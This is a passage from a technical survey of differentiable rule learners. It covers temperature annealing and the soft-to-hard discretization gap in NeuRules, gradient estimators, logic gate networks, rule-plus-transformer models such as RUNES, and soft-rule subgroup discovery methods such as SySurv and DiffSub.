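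Training lasts 500 epochs. A batch holds up to 2,048 cases, more than the heart data contain, so each epoch is a single gradient step. For the first 250 epochs, the predicate temperature stays at 0.2 and the temperature for the choice between rules stays at 1.0. In the second half, both fall in a straight line, to 0.05 and 0.1, while gradient descent keeps adjusting all 480 numbers. (The pseudo-code that Xu and colleagues print lowers the temperatures four times too slowly and would stop at 0.1625 and 0.775. Their text gives the lower values, and their plot of a run on the heart data continues far below 0.775.)

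The table shows how this schedule affects the condition "blood pressure below 151" for three patients. It assumes that pressures from 100 to 200 were rescaled to between 0 and 1 and that the cut-off has already reached its final value.

| Epoch | Predicate temperature | Rule-choice temperature | Truth at 140 | Truth at 155 | Truth at 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 250 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
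| 375 | 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Hard rule | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the last epoch, the rules can be read off:

1. Copy the bounds of each condition and convert them to the feature's original unit. A bound at 0.51 becomes 151. Leave out any bound that every value in the data satisfies.
2. Delete every condition whose weight is zero and keep all the others.
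3. Sort the rules by priority, highest first.
4. Let each rule predict the class for which it has the highest score.

The last step is to test this list on patients who were not in the training data. The soft network's accuracy matters little by then, because nobody will use that network.

### The discretization gap

The discretization gap is the accuracy of the trained soft model minus the accuracy of the hard rules. It is usually positive, but it can be negative because the hard rules may correctly classify some cases that the soft model gets wrong.

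NeuRules can have such a gap because its predicate temperature stops at 0.05 rather than 0. The patient at 155 still satisfies the blood-pressure condition to degree 0.31 at the end of training.

The rest of the network does not round a truth of 0.31 down to false. Suppose the patient at 155 fully satisfies the other two conditions of the blood-pressure rule, and all three have equal weights. The harmonic mean then gives the rule a truth of 0.57. If its priority is 3, the product of truth and priority is 1.72. A rule further down the list that applies fully and has a priority of 1 has a product of 1. Ignoring the random noise, the blood-pressure rule therefore gets over 99 percent of the weight in the prediction, and the soft network predicts "no heart disease". In the hard list, the blood-pressure rule does not apply, so the lower rule determines the prediction.

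With these numbers, the soft network effectively uses a cut-off of about 160, although the cut-off in the list will be 151. The difference shrinks in proportion to the temperature. At a temperature of 0.005, the two models would disagree only between 151 and about 151.9.

The gap also affects training. If the patient at 155 is healthy, the soft network already classifies them correctly, so the loss does almost nothing to raise the cut-off. The mistake appears only in the hard list, after training.

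Conditions with small weights can add to the gap between the soft and hard rules, because only the hard rule counts them in full. Lowering the temperature does not reduce this part of the gap. Training also cannot continue at a temperature near zero, because almost no patient is then close enough to a cut-off to move it.

Xu and colleagues plot the difference between the soft and hard truth of a rule, which shrinks as the predicate temperature falls from 0.2 to 0.05. They do not report accuracy before and after the conversion, so the size of the accuracy gap in NeuRules is unknown. They also varied the starting temperatures from 0.16 to 0.24 for the predicates and from 0.8 to 1.2 for the rule choice, with no noticeable effect on the F1 score. The final temperatures matter more for the gap, but the published test does not cover them.

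### Hardening the conditions first

RULES, the network for event sequences, starts with its predicate and conjunction temperatures at 1. It lowers the predicate temperature to 0 first, then the conjunction temperature. According to *What Comes Next and Why*, this was more stable than lowering both together.

The form of the conjunction suggests why. Near a temperature of zero, a conjunction is true only if all its conditions are exactly true. If the conjunctions hardened while the predicates were still soft, nearly every rule would be false for nearly every case and would get hardly any gradient.

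Once both temperatures are near zero, exact logical functions replace the soft ones. On real data, RULES then simplifies the rules, puts them back into the network, and retrains only the output layer. This adapts the scores to conditions that are now strictly true or false, which can recover some of the accuracy lost in hardening.

Xu and colleagues don't describe such a step for NeuRules, but a simple version would be easy to add. Each hard rule could predict the most common class among the training cases it decides. This would correct a rule's prediction but not a misplaced cut-off.

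### Hard in the forward pass, soft in the backward pass

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the derivatives. NeuRules uses the soft model in both. Several other learners use the hard model in the forward pass, so that the loss measures the rules people will read. But a hard model has no useful derivatives, so the backward pass needs a substitute. Methods that supply one are called gradient estimators.

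**Straight-through estimation** replaces the derivative of each hard step in the backward pass. For the patient at 155, the forward pass computes exactly 0 for "blood pressure below 151", and the backward pass uses the slope of the soft predicate at 155, which is about 0.04 per millimetre at a temperature of 5 millimetres. A cruder version treats the step as the identity function, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. DR-Net clips the identity so inputs far below the threshold get no gradient.

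**Gradient grafting**, which RRL introduced, runs a complete soft copy of the model next to the hard one. The loss is computed from the hard output $y_{\text{hard}}$, and its derivative continues through the soft copy. For a parameter $\theta$, the training signal is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\bigg|_{y\,=\,y_{\text{hard}}} \cdot \frac{\partial y_{\text{soft}}}{\partial \theta}.$$

The hard list misclassifies the healthy patient at 155, so the first factor is large even though the soft copy classifies the patient correctly. The cut-off therefore gets an update that soft training would not give it.

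Grafting and straight-through estimation take derivatives at different values. Suppose a rule multiplies three conditions with hard truths 1, 0 and 0. Straight-through estimation uses these values, so the derivative of the product with respect to the second condition is $1 \times 0 = 0$. Grafting uses the truths in the soft copy, which might be 0.9, 0.45 and 0.4, so the same derivative is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$.

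**Gumbel-softmax**, which NeuRules uses to choose between rules, adds random noise to each option's score before the softmax. The noise is chosen so that each option's probability of scoring highest equals its softmax share without noise. An option with a share of 0.6 scores highest in 60 percent of draws, so the other options also regularly get the largest weight. The forward pass uses the noisy mixture, and the backward pass uses its ordinary derivative. In a straight-through variant, the forward pass uses only the highest-scoring option.

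| Method | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Soft training | Soft model | Its own derivative |
| Straight-through | Hard model | Soft or constant slope for each hard step, at the hard values |
| Gradient grafting | Hard model, with a soft copy beside it | Loss derivative at the hard output, then through the soft copy |
| Gumbel-softmax | Noisy mixture of the options | Its own derivative |
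| Gumbel straight-through | The winning option only | Derivative of the noisy mixture |

FLARE uses a form of grafting to choose the conditions of its rules. Each candidate condition $q$ has a trainable weight, and a softmax turns the weights into shares $\rho_q$. The forward pass uses only the candidate $q^*$ with the largest weight. If $h_q$ is the truth of candidate $q$ and there are $Q$ candidates, the backward pass takes the derivative of

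$$(1-k)\,\rho_{q^*}h_{q^*} + \frac{k}{Q}\sum_q \rho_q h_q,$$

where $k$ falls from 1 towards 0 during training.

Suppose three candidates have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and truths of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 for a patient, and a truer condition would lower the loss. At $k = 1$ and a softmax temperature of 1, the derivatives for the three weights are −0.03, 0.05 and −0.02, so the second candidate gains weight and may overtake the first. At $k = 0$, the derivatives are 0.05, −0.03 and −0.02, so the first candidate gains weight even though the second is much truer. Lowering $k$ thus makes the rules settle on their conditions, even though the forward pass is hard from the start.

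### Exchanging estimators between learners

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained five published learners with one another's estimators and changed nothing else. The table gives macro-F1 on their 42 OpenML-CC18 datasets, with each learner's own method in bold.

| Learner | Straight-through | Grafting | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 31.10 | **66.84** | 58.80 |
| RL-Net | **63.65** | 58.54 | 55.11 |
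| DR-Net | **57.98** | 63.21 | 41.26 |
| GradTree | **60.71** | 59.59 | 57.07 |
| NeuRules | 59.55 | 62.90 | **63.96** |

Most learners do best with the method they were designed for. DR-Net is the exception, gaining 5.23 points from grafting. On TabArena, a second collection with 38 tasks, it gains 1.29 points.

Some of the low scores come from training that failed completely. With straight-through estimation, RRL mostly predicted a single class because its conjunction has no gradient when its weights are exactly 0 or 1. The soft copy in grafting avoids those values. DR-Net and RL-Net failed in a similar way with the unclipped identity, scoring 34.80 and 32.56.

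For NeuRules, soft training scores 1.06 points higher than grafting on CC18, but the difference is not statistically significant. On TabArena, soft training scores 63.70 and grafting scores 60.31, a significant difference. Straight-through estimation is significantly worse on both collections.

Soft training hurts FLARE as well as the other four learners. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained FLARE with soft choices of conditions and converted them to hard choices only at the end, its score fell from 73.60 to 65.17 with 100 one-condition rules, and from 74.17 to 66.37 with 20 longer rules added. With the one-condition rules alone, the soft search scored about 6 points lower than choosing conditions at random.

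Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this to the difference between the model that is trained and the one that is used. A soft choice of condition in FLARE is a mixture, such as 40 percent "age is young", 35 percent "blood pressure is high" and 25 percent "sex is male". The points are fitted to that mixture, but the finished rule keeps only "age is young".

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the best estimator for FLARE is also soft in the forward pass. Gumbel-softmax scored 74.29 with the 100 one-condition rules, 0.69 points above grafting. It differs from the failed soft version by adding noise and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01, so that by the end nearly all of the mixture consists of a single condition. The temperature of the failed version apparently stayed fixed.

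A smaller experiment on nine datasets separates the effects of the noise and the falling temperature. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez removed the noise but still lowered the temperature. The score was no better than with grafting, but they report no collapse. The noise therefore seems to account for the small gain over grafting, while the falling temperature probably prevents the collapse. With the noise, an average of 7.3 conditions were tried for each rule during training, compared with 4.6 under grafting.

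That would also explain why soft training suits NeuRules, the only one of the five published learners designed to train with falling temperatures. The soft parts also differ, since a slightly soft cut-off in NeuRules still resembles the hard one and affects only patients near it, whereas a mixture of three conditions in FLARE may resemble none of them. The study does not test NeuRules at fixed temperatures or DR-Net with falling ones. Either experiment would show how much of the difference comes from annealing.

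### Evidence from logic gate networks

Researchers have studied the discretization gap most in logic gate networks. Each gate takes two yes-or-no inputs and applies one of the 16 possible logical functions, such as AND or "the first but not the second". During training, a gate computes a softmax-weighted mixture of all 16, and afterwards it keeps only the function with the largest weight. With millions of gates, these networks are hardly readable, but they make the same transition from soft to hard as rule learners.

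In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about three million gates to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Hardening an ordinary network could reduce its accuracy by about 3 percent, and the loss was larger in deeper networks. After training, 49.81 percent of the gates still spread their weight across the 16 functions about as evenly as they had before.

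With Gumbel straight-through estimation, no gates remained undecided, the gap shrank by 98 percent, and training took less than a quarter of the time. The ordinary network was still improving at the 48-hour limit, so part of its gap may come from unfinished training.

To separate the effects, Yousefi and colleagues also tried the noise without the hard forward pass. This already reduced the gap. Making the forward pass hard reduced it further but slowed learning slightly. They argue that noise helps because it favours solutions that tolerate small changes. Averaged over the noise, the loss is approximately

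$$L + \frac{\pi^2}{12\,t^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $t$ is the temperature and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. A solution in a narrow valley has high curvature and gets a penalty. In a wide valley, replacing a mixture with its largest component changes the loss less.

These experiments kept the temperature constant during training. The best accuracy was between 56.6 and 57.8 percent for temperatures from 0.05 to 1, but only 49.0 percent for a temperature of 2. So training can close the gap without annealing if the forward pass is already hard.

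### A small gap does not mean good rules

Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, points out that a hard model can be poor even when the discretization gap is small. If a soft model and its hard version are equally bad, the discretization gap is zero. The discrete optimality gap is still large, because it compares the trained hard model with the best possible hard model.

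Gerlach proves that hardening a model can raise its loss even when every unit strongly favors one output. Suppose a network has 100 units, each with a 99 percent probability of outputting 0 and a 1 percent probability of outputting 1. The network adds up their outputs and multiplies the sum by 0.64. The soft sum is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, so the prediction is 0.64, which is ideal if 64 percent of the cases are positive and the loss is the squared error. Hardening sets every unit to its more probable output, 0, so the prediction drops to 0 and the loss rises by $0.64^2 = 0.41$. A hard network with exactly one unit set to 1 would still predict 0.64. With more units, each unit's probability of outputting 0 can be even closer to 1, and hardening raises the loss by the same amount.

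Additive rule models can have this problem because many slightly true rules can add up, as they did for the 27-year-old woman in the FLARE example. FLARE avoids the loss because it never hardens its degrees of truth.

Gerlach also measured the damage from making a single gate in a trained network hard. How undecided the gate was only weakly predicted this damage, with rank correlations of 0.05 to 0.37 in the four convolutional layers of one network. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gate's output, multiplied by the change in that output, predicted it better, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.99. But this estimate is reliable only for small changes. When Gerlach used it to choose a different gate, the changes were large and the estimate often got the direction of the effect wrong.

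The timing of the conversion matters more than the order in which gates harden. A network that Gerlach hardened only after 600,000 training steps classified 64.63 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Hardening all the gates after 400,000 steps and then continuing to train gave 66.41 percent. Hardening them one by one, in an order based on the estimated damage, gave 66.25 percent. The other networks showed a similar pattern, though some gained less. This suggests hardening a rule learner's conditions before training ends so that the other parameters have time to adapt.

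### Annealed routing on small logical functions

In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, Pavlov (2026) reports a case in which annealing closes the gap entirely. The network builds logical functions of two inputs from four basic ones, including AND and XOR. A table of weights, called the routing, determines which basic function each output uses, and a sign can negate that function. The Sinkhorn procedure alternately rescales the table's rows and columns until each sums to 1. As the temperature falls, one entry in each row approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

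Hardening this network did not reduce its accuracy in any of ten runs. Hardening reduced accuracy by 18.75 percentage points when the network had no Sinkhorn constraint, and by 43.75 points for an ordinary neural network.

The result is weaker evidence about annealing than it seems, because the routing started close to the correct answer and did not move measurably during training. A version that fixed the correct routing and learned only the signs did equally well. From a random start, only three of ten runs succeeded, and hardening lowered performance by 12.5 points on average.

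A soft routing that classifies every case correctly at some temperature can still make errors when it is made hard, although Pavlov also states that it cannot. For example, a soft routing that gives three inputs nearly equal weights can compute their majority vote, but the hard routing keeps only one input, which agrees with the majority in six of the eight possible cases.

An earlier stage of the same study provides a more direct comparison, in which the network had to learn weights of −1, 0 or 1 for the basic functions. Straight-through estimation did not converge, whereas Gumbel-softmax with a temperature falling from 1.0 to 0.01 found correct weights for all four functions. This agrees with the NeuRules results, but it is weak evidence about larger problems because each function has only four possible inputs.

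### Reading out rules without loss

*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) removes the discretization gap by using the minimum for AND, the maximum for OR, and $1-x$ for NOT $x$. With these operations, rounding the inputs at one half and then applying the logic gives the same answer as applying the logic first and rounding the result.

This is because the minimum of several truth values is above one half exactly when all of them are, the maximum is above one half exactly when at least one of them is, and $1-x$ is above one half exactly when $x$ is below it. The product lacks this property. Two conditions at 0.7 both round to true, but their product is 0.49, which rounds to false.

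In Logic of Hypotheses, a person writes a formula with open choices, such as "[a or b] and [c or d]", and training selects one option from each bracket. Each option gets a trainable score. To turn the scores into weights, the method subtracts the average of the two highest scores from all of them and applies a sigmoid. For three options, scores of 2, 1 and −1 become 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, which gives weights of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.08 at a temperature of 1. Barring ties, exactly one weight is above one half, so rounding selects that option.

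The hard formula therefore makes the same predictions as the rounded soft model throughout training, and the temperature does not have to fall. This also works with soft cut-offs, because "blood pressure below 151" has a truth above one half exactly when the pressure is below 151, at any temperature. If NeuRules used the minimum, the blood-pressure rule would have a truth of at most 0.31 for the patient at 155, and rounding would correctly switch it off. But the rules would also have to be combined by minimum and maximum, because multiplying their unrounded truths by priorities or points would bring the gap back.

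The minimum passes a gradient to only one condition at a time, so training easily gets stuck. Bizzaro and Daniele add Gumbel noise to the scores at every training step to get it unstuck. Even when the read-out is lossless, the rules can be bad, because the formula may already have been a poor solution before rounding.

Bizzaro and Daniele contrast their method with two others that lack this guarantee. The Multi-Layer Logical Perceptron (MLLP) also learns layers of ANDs and ORs, but it uses the product, so the rules extracted from it can be less accurate than the network. Differentiable logic networks (DLN), the logic gate networks described above, fix the connections and learn which of the 16 functions each unit computes, whereas Logic of Hypotheses fixes the functions and learns the connections. Its formulas contain only AND, OR and NOT in an arrangement that a person chose, which makes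 them easier to read than deeply nested combinations of 16 functions.

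## Rule layers combined with other neural networks

A rule layer can be combined with an uninterpretable model, and how much of a prediction the rules explain depends on where that model is placed. RUNES places a neural network beside the rules and adds the two outputs. A concept bottleneck model places the network before the rules, where it turns an image into facts the rules can use. In subgroup discovery, the other model only supplies a training signal, and the finished rule works without it.

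### How RULES turns past events into a prediction

For example, RULES predicts a customer's next purchase from conditions such as "a computer case 1 to 43 days ago". For each past event $l$, it multiplies the soft match for the product by the soft interval for the delay. The result, $q_l$, measures how well that event fits the condition.

The condition holds if at least one past event fits, so RULES combines these degrees with a soft OR:

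$$p = \frac{\sum_l q_l\, e^{q_l/(0.1t)}}{\sum_l e^{q_l/(0.1t)}}.$$

This is an average that gives the best-fitting events the most weight, and it approaches the maximum as the temperature $t$ falls. The factor 0.1 matters for long histories. If one of 100 past events fits to degree 0.9 and the other 99 to degree 0.1, the formula gives 0.87 at $t = 1$. Without the factor it would give 0.12, because the 99 poor fits would outweigh the good one.

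The next layer joins these conditions with the soft AND described earlier. The output layer is an additive rule model with one class per possible event, and a softmax turns the total scores into probabilities. RULES also needs the time of the next event as input, because it measures delays back from that time. If events come at irregular times, a user or a second model must supply this time.

Adding the same amount to every event's score doesn't change the output of a softmax, so only the differences between a rule's points matter. To put a rule into words, RULES subtracts the rule's average and lists the events with at least 85 or 90 percent of its highest remaining score. Under one rule from Amazon purchase records, a customer who bought a computer case in the last 43 days, a processor in the last 21 and a computer drive in the last 69 is more likely than usual to buy a motherboard, a power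 supply or a graphics card next. In the training data, 114 of the purchases made while these conditions held, or 13 percent, were one of those three products.

### A transformer that corrects the rules

RUNES adds a residual network to RULES. Once the rules are hard, RUNES freezes them and trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on the same sequences. The transformer outputs a correction for each possible event, which RUNES adds to the event's score from the rules. Freezing the rules first keeps the transformer from learning patterns that the rules could have learned.

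Suppose a customer bought a film last week, and the rules give 1.5 points to another film and 0.5 to a book. If the transformer adds −0.3 to the film's score and 1.8 to the book's, the totals are 1.2 and 2.3, and the prediction changes from the film to the book. A reader can see that the transformer shifted the scores by 2.1 points in the book's favor, but can't see why it did so.

The transformer has to be trained with the rule scores already added to its own. *What Comes Next and Why* tested this by training a transformer separately and adding its scores to those of the rules afterwards. This raised the loss from 4.85 to 5.76 on the Amazon data and from 1.18 to 1.39 on logs from a steel plant.

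### Recovering planted rules

To check whether RULES finds the rules that generated a dataset, the researchers created sets of 20 random rules over 128 possible events. Each rule had one to eight conditions and one outcome. For each set, they generated 1,024 training sequences of 96 to 128 events. Rules filled about 30 percent of the positions, and random events filled the rest. The researchers also varied how often a rule's conditions led to the right outcome and how many random events the model had to predict.

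They scored a learned condition by how well its interval matched the true one, dividing the overlap by the total range the two cover. If the true delay is 3 to 10 steps and the learned one is 5 to 12, the score is 5/9, or 0.56. A condition on the wrong event scores 0.

The learned rules closely matched planted ones, but RULES often replaced a long rule with a shorter one and missed some rules altogether. Recovery depended mainly on how reliably the conditions led to the right outcome, while random events did little harm. On ten datasets of purely random events, RULES correctly returned no rules. It predicted nearly as well as the transformer, and better in noisy settings.

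Readers of such a model therefore have more reason to trust the conditions in a rule than the completeness of the list. The test favoured RULES because the data came from the kind of rule it can express. The researchers also dropped rules that were right less than 5 percent of the time before measuring the match.

### Five real datasets

The real datasets are the public holidays of a European country, the notes of 100 Bach chorales, the developers who made successive changes to the Samba software, production logs from a steel rolling mill, and 1.76 million Amazon purchases. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

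| Dataset | Possible events | Rules | RULES | RUNES | Transformer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 14 | 26 | 97.57 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chorales | 20 | 33 | 21.00 | 37.00 | 39.35 |
| Commits | 119 | 51 | 19.60 | 18.31 | 20.10 |
| Rolling Mill | 556 | 77 | 34.13 | 70.44 | 71.24 |
| Amazon | 993 | 42 | 6.53 | 17.55 | 17.61 |

The rules alone come close to the transformer on Holidays and Commits. The Commits score is somewhat lucky, because the average over four random starts was 17.20. On Commits, RUNES scores lower than the rules alone because training stopped when its transformer had learned almost nothing. On the other three datasets, the residual network adds 11 to 36 points. RUNES is never more accurate than the transformer alone.

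Many of the rules make sense. One predicts Easter Monday if Good Friday was three days ago. Another predicts that a melody will move from the note A to one of its neighbours, and it was right 68 percent of the time in training. Other rules are coincidences, such as an Amazon rule that predicts an electronics accessory if the customer bought deodorant exactly 62 days ago and pyjamas exactly 87 days ago, which happened twice in the training data. These are easy to spot by checking how many cases support each rule.

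The researchers also tested PPM, a much simpler readable model that does better on some of these datasets. PPM is a Markov model that looks up what followed the most recent events in the training data. On Amazon it looks only at the last purchase and reaches 15.16 percent accuracy, more than twice that of RULES. On Holidays it needs 14 one-condition rules to reach 100 percent. The Amazon table has 993 such rules, far too many to read, but any single prediction depends mainly on one of them. A lookup table can therefore capture part of what the transformer adds to the rules.

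### What the rules explain when the residual does most of the work

The next table shows the percentage of test cases that the rules and RUNES got right, among those in which at least one rule applies. It leaves out Commits, where the residual network hardly trained.

| Dataset | Share of cases with a rule | Both right | Residual corrects the rules | Residual spoils a right answer | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
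| Holidays | 97 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chorales | 55 | 16 | 15 | 7 | 63 |
| Rolling Mill | 88 | 34 | 37 | 3 | 26 |
| Amazon | 17 | 10 | 16 | 1 | 72 |
| Average | 64 | 40 | 17 | 3 | 40 |

Averaged over the datasets with equal weight, the residual corrects the rules in 17 percent of these cases and makes a right answer wrong in 3 percent. This average includes Holidays, which the rules nearly solve on their own. Without Holidays, the residual corrects the rules in 23 percent of cases, slightly more often than it leaves a right answer unchanged (20 percent).

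From these figures, an applicable rule had already got right about 96 percent of RUNES's correct predictions on Holidays, 42 percent on Rolling Mill, 24 percent on Chorales and 10 percent on Amazon. In 83 percent of the Amazon cases, no rule applies. RULES then uses its starting scores, which favour the same product every time, so anything specific to the customer comes from the transformer.

*What Comes Next and Why* suggests trusting the rules when they agree with RUNES and taking the residual into account otherwise. Agreement is weaker evidence than this implies, because the transformer sees the same history as the rules and may favour the same answer so strongly that the rule makes no difference. A stricter test would subtract the rule's points from the total and check whether the prediction changes. This would be easy because RUNES adds the points together, but the published results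 do not include such a test.

For cases where the residual changed the rules' answer, the researchers measured how far it moved the predicted probabilities. They used a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. On Rolling Mill, harmful changes were rare above a divergence of 3 and common below 0.7, so a user could keep the rules' answer when the shift is small. These thresholds come from the test cases, so they need checking on new data, and other datasets would need their own.

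The rules could also have contributed more on Rolling Mill, where their accuracy was 43.10 percent before the researchers simplified them. Simplification cut the average rule from 7.0 conditions to 4.1 and the average interval from 25 steps to 4, but accuracy fell to 34.13 percent. (On Commits, the same procedure raised accuracy from 11.72 to 19.60 percent.) The researchers suspect that the original rules worked as entangled combinations and meant little individually.

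They also tried rules from SQS, a classical program that searches for frequent patterns in sequences. With SQS's rules instead of its own, RULES reached 54.21 percent on Rolling Mill, but it could use up to 200 rules, compared with 77 before. SQS did worse on the three other datasets on which it finished. The residual's large share on Rolling Mill is therefore partly due to which rules RULES found and kept. The 77 rules describe some regularities in the plant's logs but do not account for most of RUNES's correct predictions.

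### Rules over concepts that a network detects

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. A network first detects concepts that people have defined, such as "the bill is hooked". A second model, the head, then predicts the class from the concepts alone. The head is usually a linear model such as logistic regression, but it can also be a rule learner.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested FLARE as a head on three image datasets. CUB has 200 bird species and 112 concepts, SUN has 717 kinds of scene and 102 concepts, and Derm7pt has five groups of skin diagnoses and 12 concepts from a dermatologists' checklist. The image network Inception v3 detected the concepts. Each head was trained either on the true concepts, annotated by people, or on the detected ones. All heads then classified test images from detected concepts. LogicCBM and Deep Concept Reasoner are rule-based heads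 that other researchers designed for this task. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

| Head | CUB, true | CUB, detected | SUN, true | SUN, detected | Derm7pt, true | Derm7pt, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 44.27 | 43.93 | 12.73 | 12.44 | 35.06 | 45.35 |
| Logistic regression | 45.53 | 43.58 | 12.69 | 10.89 | 39.53 | 36.52 |
| LogicCBM | 40.41 | 38.50 | 8.35 | 7.06 | 32.97 | 28.77 |
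| RRL | 29.92 | 28.52 | 7.17 | 6.34 | 36.65 | 28.10 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 23.23 | 25.44 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 30.37 | 31.77 |
| NeuRules | 19.29 | 23.04 | 3.57 | 4.21 | 33.94 | 26.21 |

FLARE is the best rule-based head in five of the six columns. It is about level with logistic regression on CUB, where the differences of 0.35 and 1.26 points are about as large as the variation between runs. This is unsurprising because FLARE also sums weighted evidence, mostly from rules with a single condition.

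NeuRules falls far behind on the birds and scenes but not on the skin images. Its rule list needs at least one rule for every class it can predict, or about 200 rules for CUB and 717 for SUN. A FLARE rule scores every class at once, so a condition such as "the bill is hooked" can count for dozens of species and against the rest.

On Derm7pt, FLARE scores 10 points higher when trained on detected concepts than on true ones, while most other heads lose between 3 and 9 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez do not explain this. Scores on Derm7pt vary between runs, by nearly 3 points for FLARE and over 9 for NeuRules, so part of the gain may be chance. If the rest is real, FLARE has probably learned something about how this particular detector behaves.

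That would change what the rules mean. Suppose the detector gives "streaks" a value of 0.4 whenever a lesion is dark, whether or not it has streaks. A head trained on these outputs can learn the rule "if streaks is medium, add points for melanoma". The rule improves the predictions, but it responds to darkness, and a doctor would think it is about streaks.

A rule that uses a badly detected concept is therefore easy to read but doesn't reliably describe the images it applies to. For example, if a concept is present in 5 percent of images and a detector is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the concept is present, then out of 1,000 images the detector reports the concept correctly in 45 and wrongly in 95. When a rule that requires the concept applies, the concept is present only about a third of the time. Longer rules make this worse. If a rule has three conditions, each detected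 with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors, all three are detected correctly in only 73 percent of images.

Better detection does not help if the concept is vague. If two dermatologists disagree about which lesions count as "irregular", the detector learns some mixture of their habits, and a third doctor cannot tell exactly what a rule about irregular lesions means. The fatigue detector in the section on soft predicates has a related weakness. Its if-then rules use four scores that the network computes itself, so the meaning of "the score is high" depends entirely on training.

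The experiment cannot distinguish errors caused by bad detection from errors caused by a poor choice of concepts, because it tested every head on detected concepts. Testing the same heads on the annotated concepts would show how well the rules work without detection errors. A user can make a similar check on a single image by correcting a wrong concept and seeing whether the prediction improves.

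### Soft rules that describe unusual subgroups

SyFlow searches for a group with an unusual distribution of some quantity, such as wages. Normalizing flows, neural networks that learn the shape of a distribution, estimate how wages are distributed in the group and in the whole population. The KL divergence between the two distributions measures how unusual the group is. Gradient descent adjusts the bounds and weights of the soft rule that defines the group to increase this divergence. After training, a person can read the rule without the flows.

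*Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (Al Rahwanji, Xu et al., 2026) applies the same soft rule to data on the time until an event, such as a relapse. Many such records are censored, meaning that observation ended before the event happened. Its method, SySurv, replaces the flows with a random survival forest, an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network. The forest estimates a survival curve for each patient, which gives the probability over time that the event has not yet happened. The area between a patient's curve and the average curve, $d_i$, measures how unusual the patient is.

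If $m_i$ is the soft membership of patient $i$ in the group and $N = \sum_i m_i$ is the size of the group, SySurv maximises

$$N^{\gamma}\cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i d_i.$$

The second factor is the average unusualness $\bar d$ of the members. On its own, it would favour tiny groups of extreme patients, so the first factor rewards size. The derivative with respect to one patient's membership shows the balance between the two:

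$$N^{\gamma-1}\big(d_i - (1-\gamma)\,\bar d\,\big).$$

At $\gamma = 0$, adding a patient to a group helps only if the patient is more unusual than the group's average. At $\gamma = 0.2$, being 80 percent as unusual as the average is enough, and at $\gamma = 1$, adding almost any patient helps. Al Rahwanji and colleagues almost always ended up with values between 0 and 0.2. To find further groups, SySurv adds a term that rewards differences from the groups it has already found.

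The areas include deviations in both directions. Suppose the average chance of surviving five years is 0.7, and half the patients in a group have a chance of 0.9 and half have a chance of 0.5. Each patient deviates by 0.2, so the group counts as unusual, although its average is also 0.7. Al Rahwanji and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage because it reveals differences that do not show up in averages. But a doctor cannot learn from a rule for such a group whether its members do well or badly.

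The artificial data contained 10,000 subjects. Two features defined a planted group of 20 percent of them, in which the event came five times as early. SySurv recovered this group with an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with about 0.55 for the next best method, EsmamDS. The competing methods used five bins per feature, and the bin edges generally did not match the planted bounds, so part of SySurv's advantage probably comes from learning its cut-offs.

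On 11 of 13 real datasets, SySurv found the most unusual group by its own measure. By the logrank statistic, which the competitors optimise, it was best on eight, and its average rank was only slightly better than that of the next method (2.04 against 2.19). Its rules can be long. In unemployment data, a competitor found the one-condition rule "has unemployment insurance" for people who take long to find work, while SySurv used five conditions, including age above 47.43. SySurv can prune conditions afterwards as long as the group stays almost the same, but it does not do so by default.

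A search this flexible can always find an unusual group by chance. Al Rahwanji and colleagues therefore shuffle the outcomes among the patients at least 1,000 times, repeat the whole search each time, and compare the real result with those from the shuffled data. They tested groups of patients with head and neck cancer this way, using the activity of 158 genes as features. Among 190 patients who had surgery before radiochemotherapy, two groups of 12 patients with poor results passed. Among 136 patients without surgery, none of the four groups did. Gradient descent produces a precise-looking rule whether or not a group passes, so the test matters more than the form of the rule.

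### Where two populations differ

Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, look for a group in which two populations, such as men and women, have very different outcomes. Their method, DiffSub, trains the soft rule to maximise

$$G \cdot E - \lambda C.$$

Here $E$ is the divergence between the outcomes of the two populations inside the group. $G$ grows with the share of each population that the group covers, so a rule that fits almost no women scores poorly however many men it fits. $C$ measures how well other features still predict the outcome within the group. For example, if most of the men in a group are 60 and most of the women are 50, age may be the real reason more of the men are ill. Penalising $C$ favours groups in which age makes little difference. DiffSub estimates these quantities with simple frequencies, smoothed histograms and random forests, so it uses no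 second neural network either.

DiffSub finds groups that an ordinary search overlooks. In hospital data on COVID-19, a standard program picked out patients under 74 without certain vascular diseases. They died less often than other patients, but the death rate differed little between the sexes. DiffSub found a group of diabetic patients who were not Black and had neither cerebrovascular disease nor hypertension. Their overall death rate was not unusually high, but a much larger share of the men died than of the women. DiffSub can also search for groups with the smallest difference between the sexes. In the heart disease data, men have the disease much more often than women overall, but DiffSub found similarly high rates in both sexes among younger people with high cholesterol and a high maximum heart rate.

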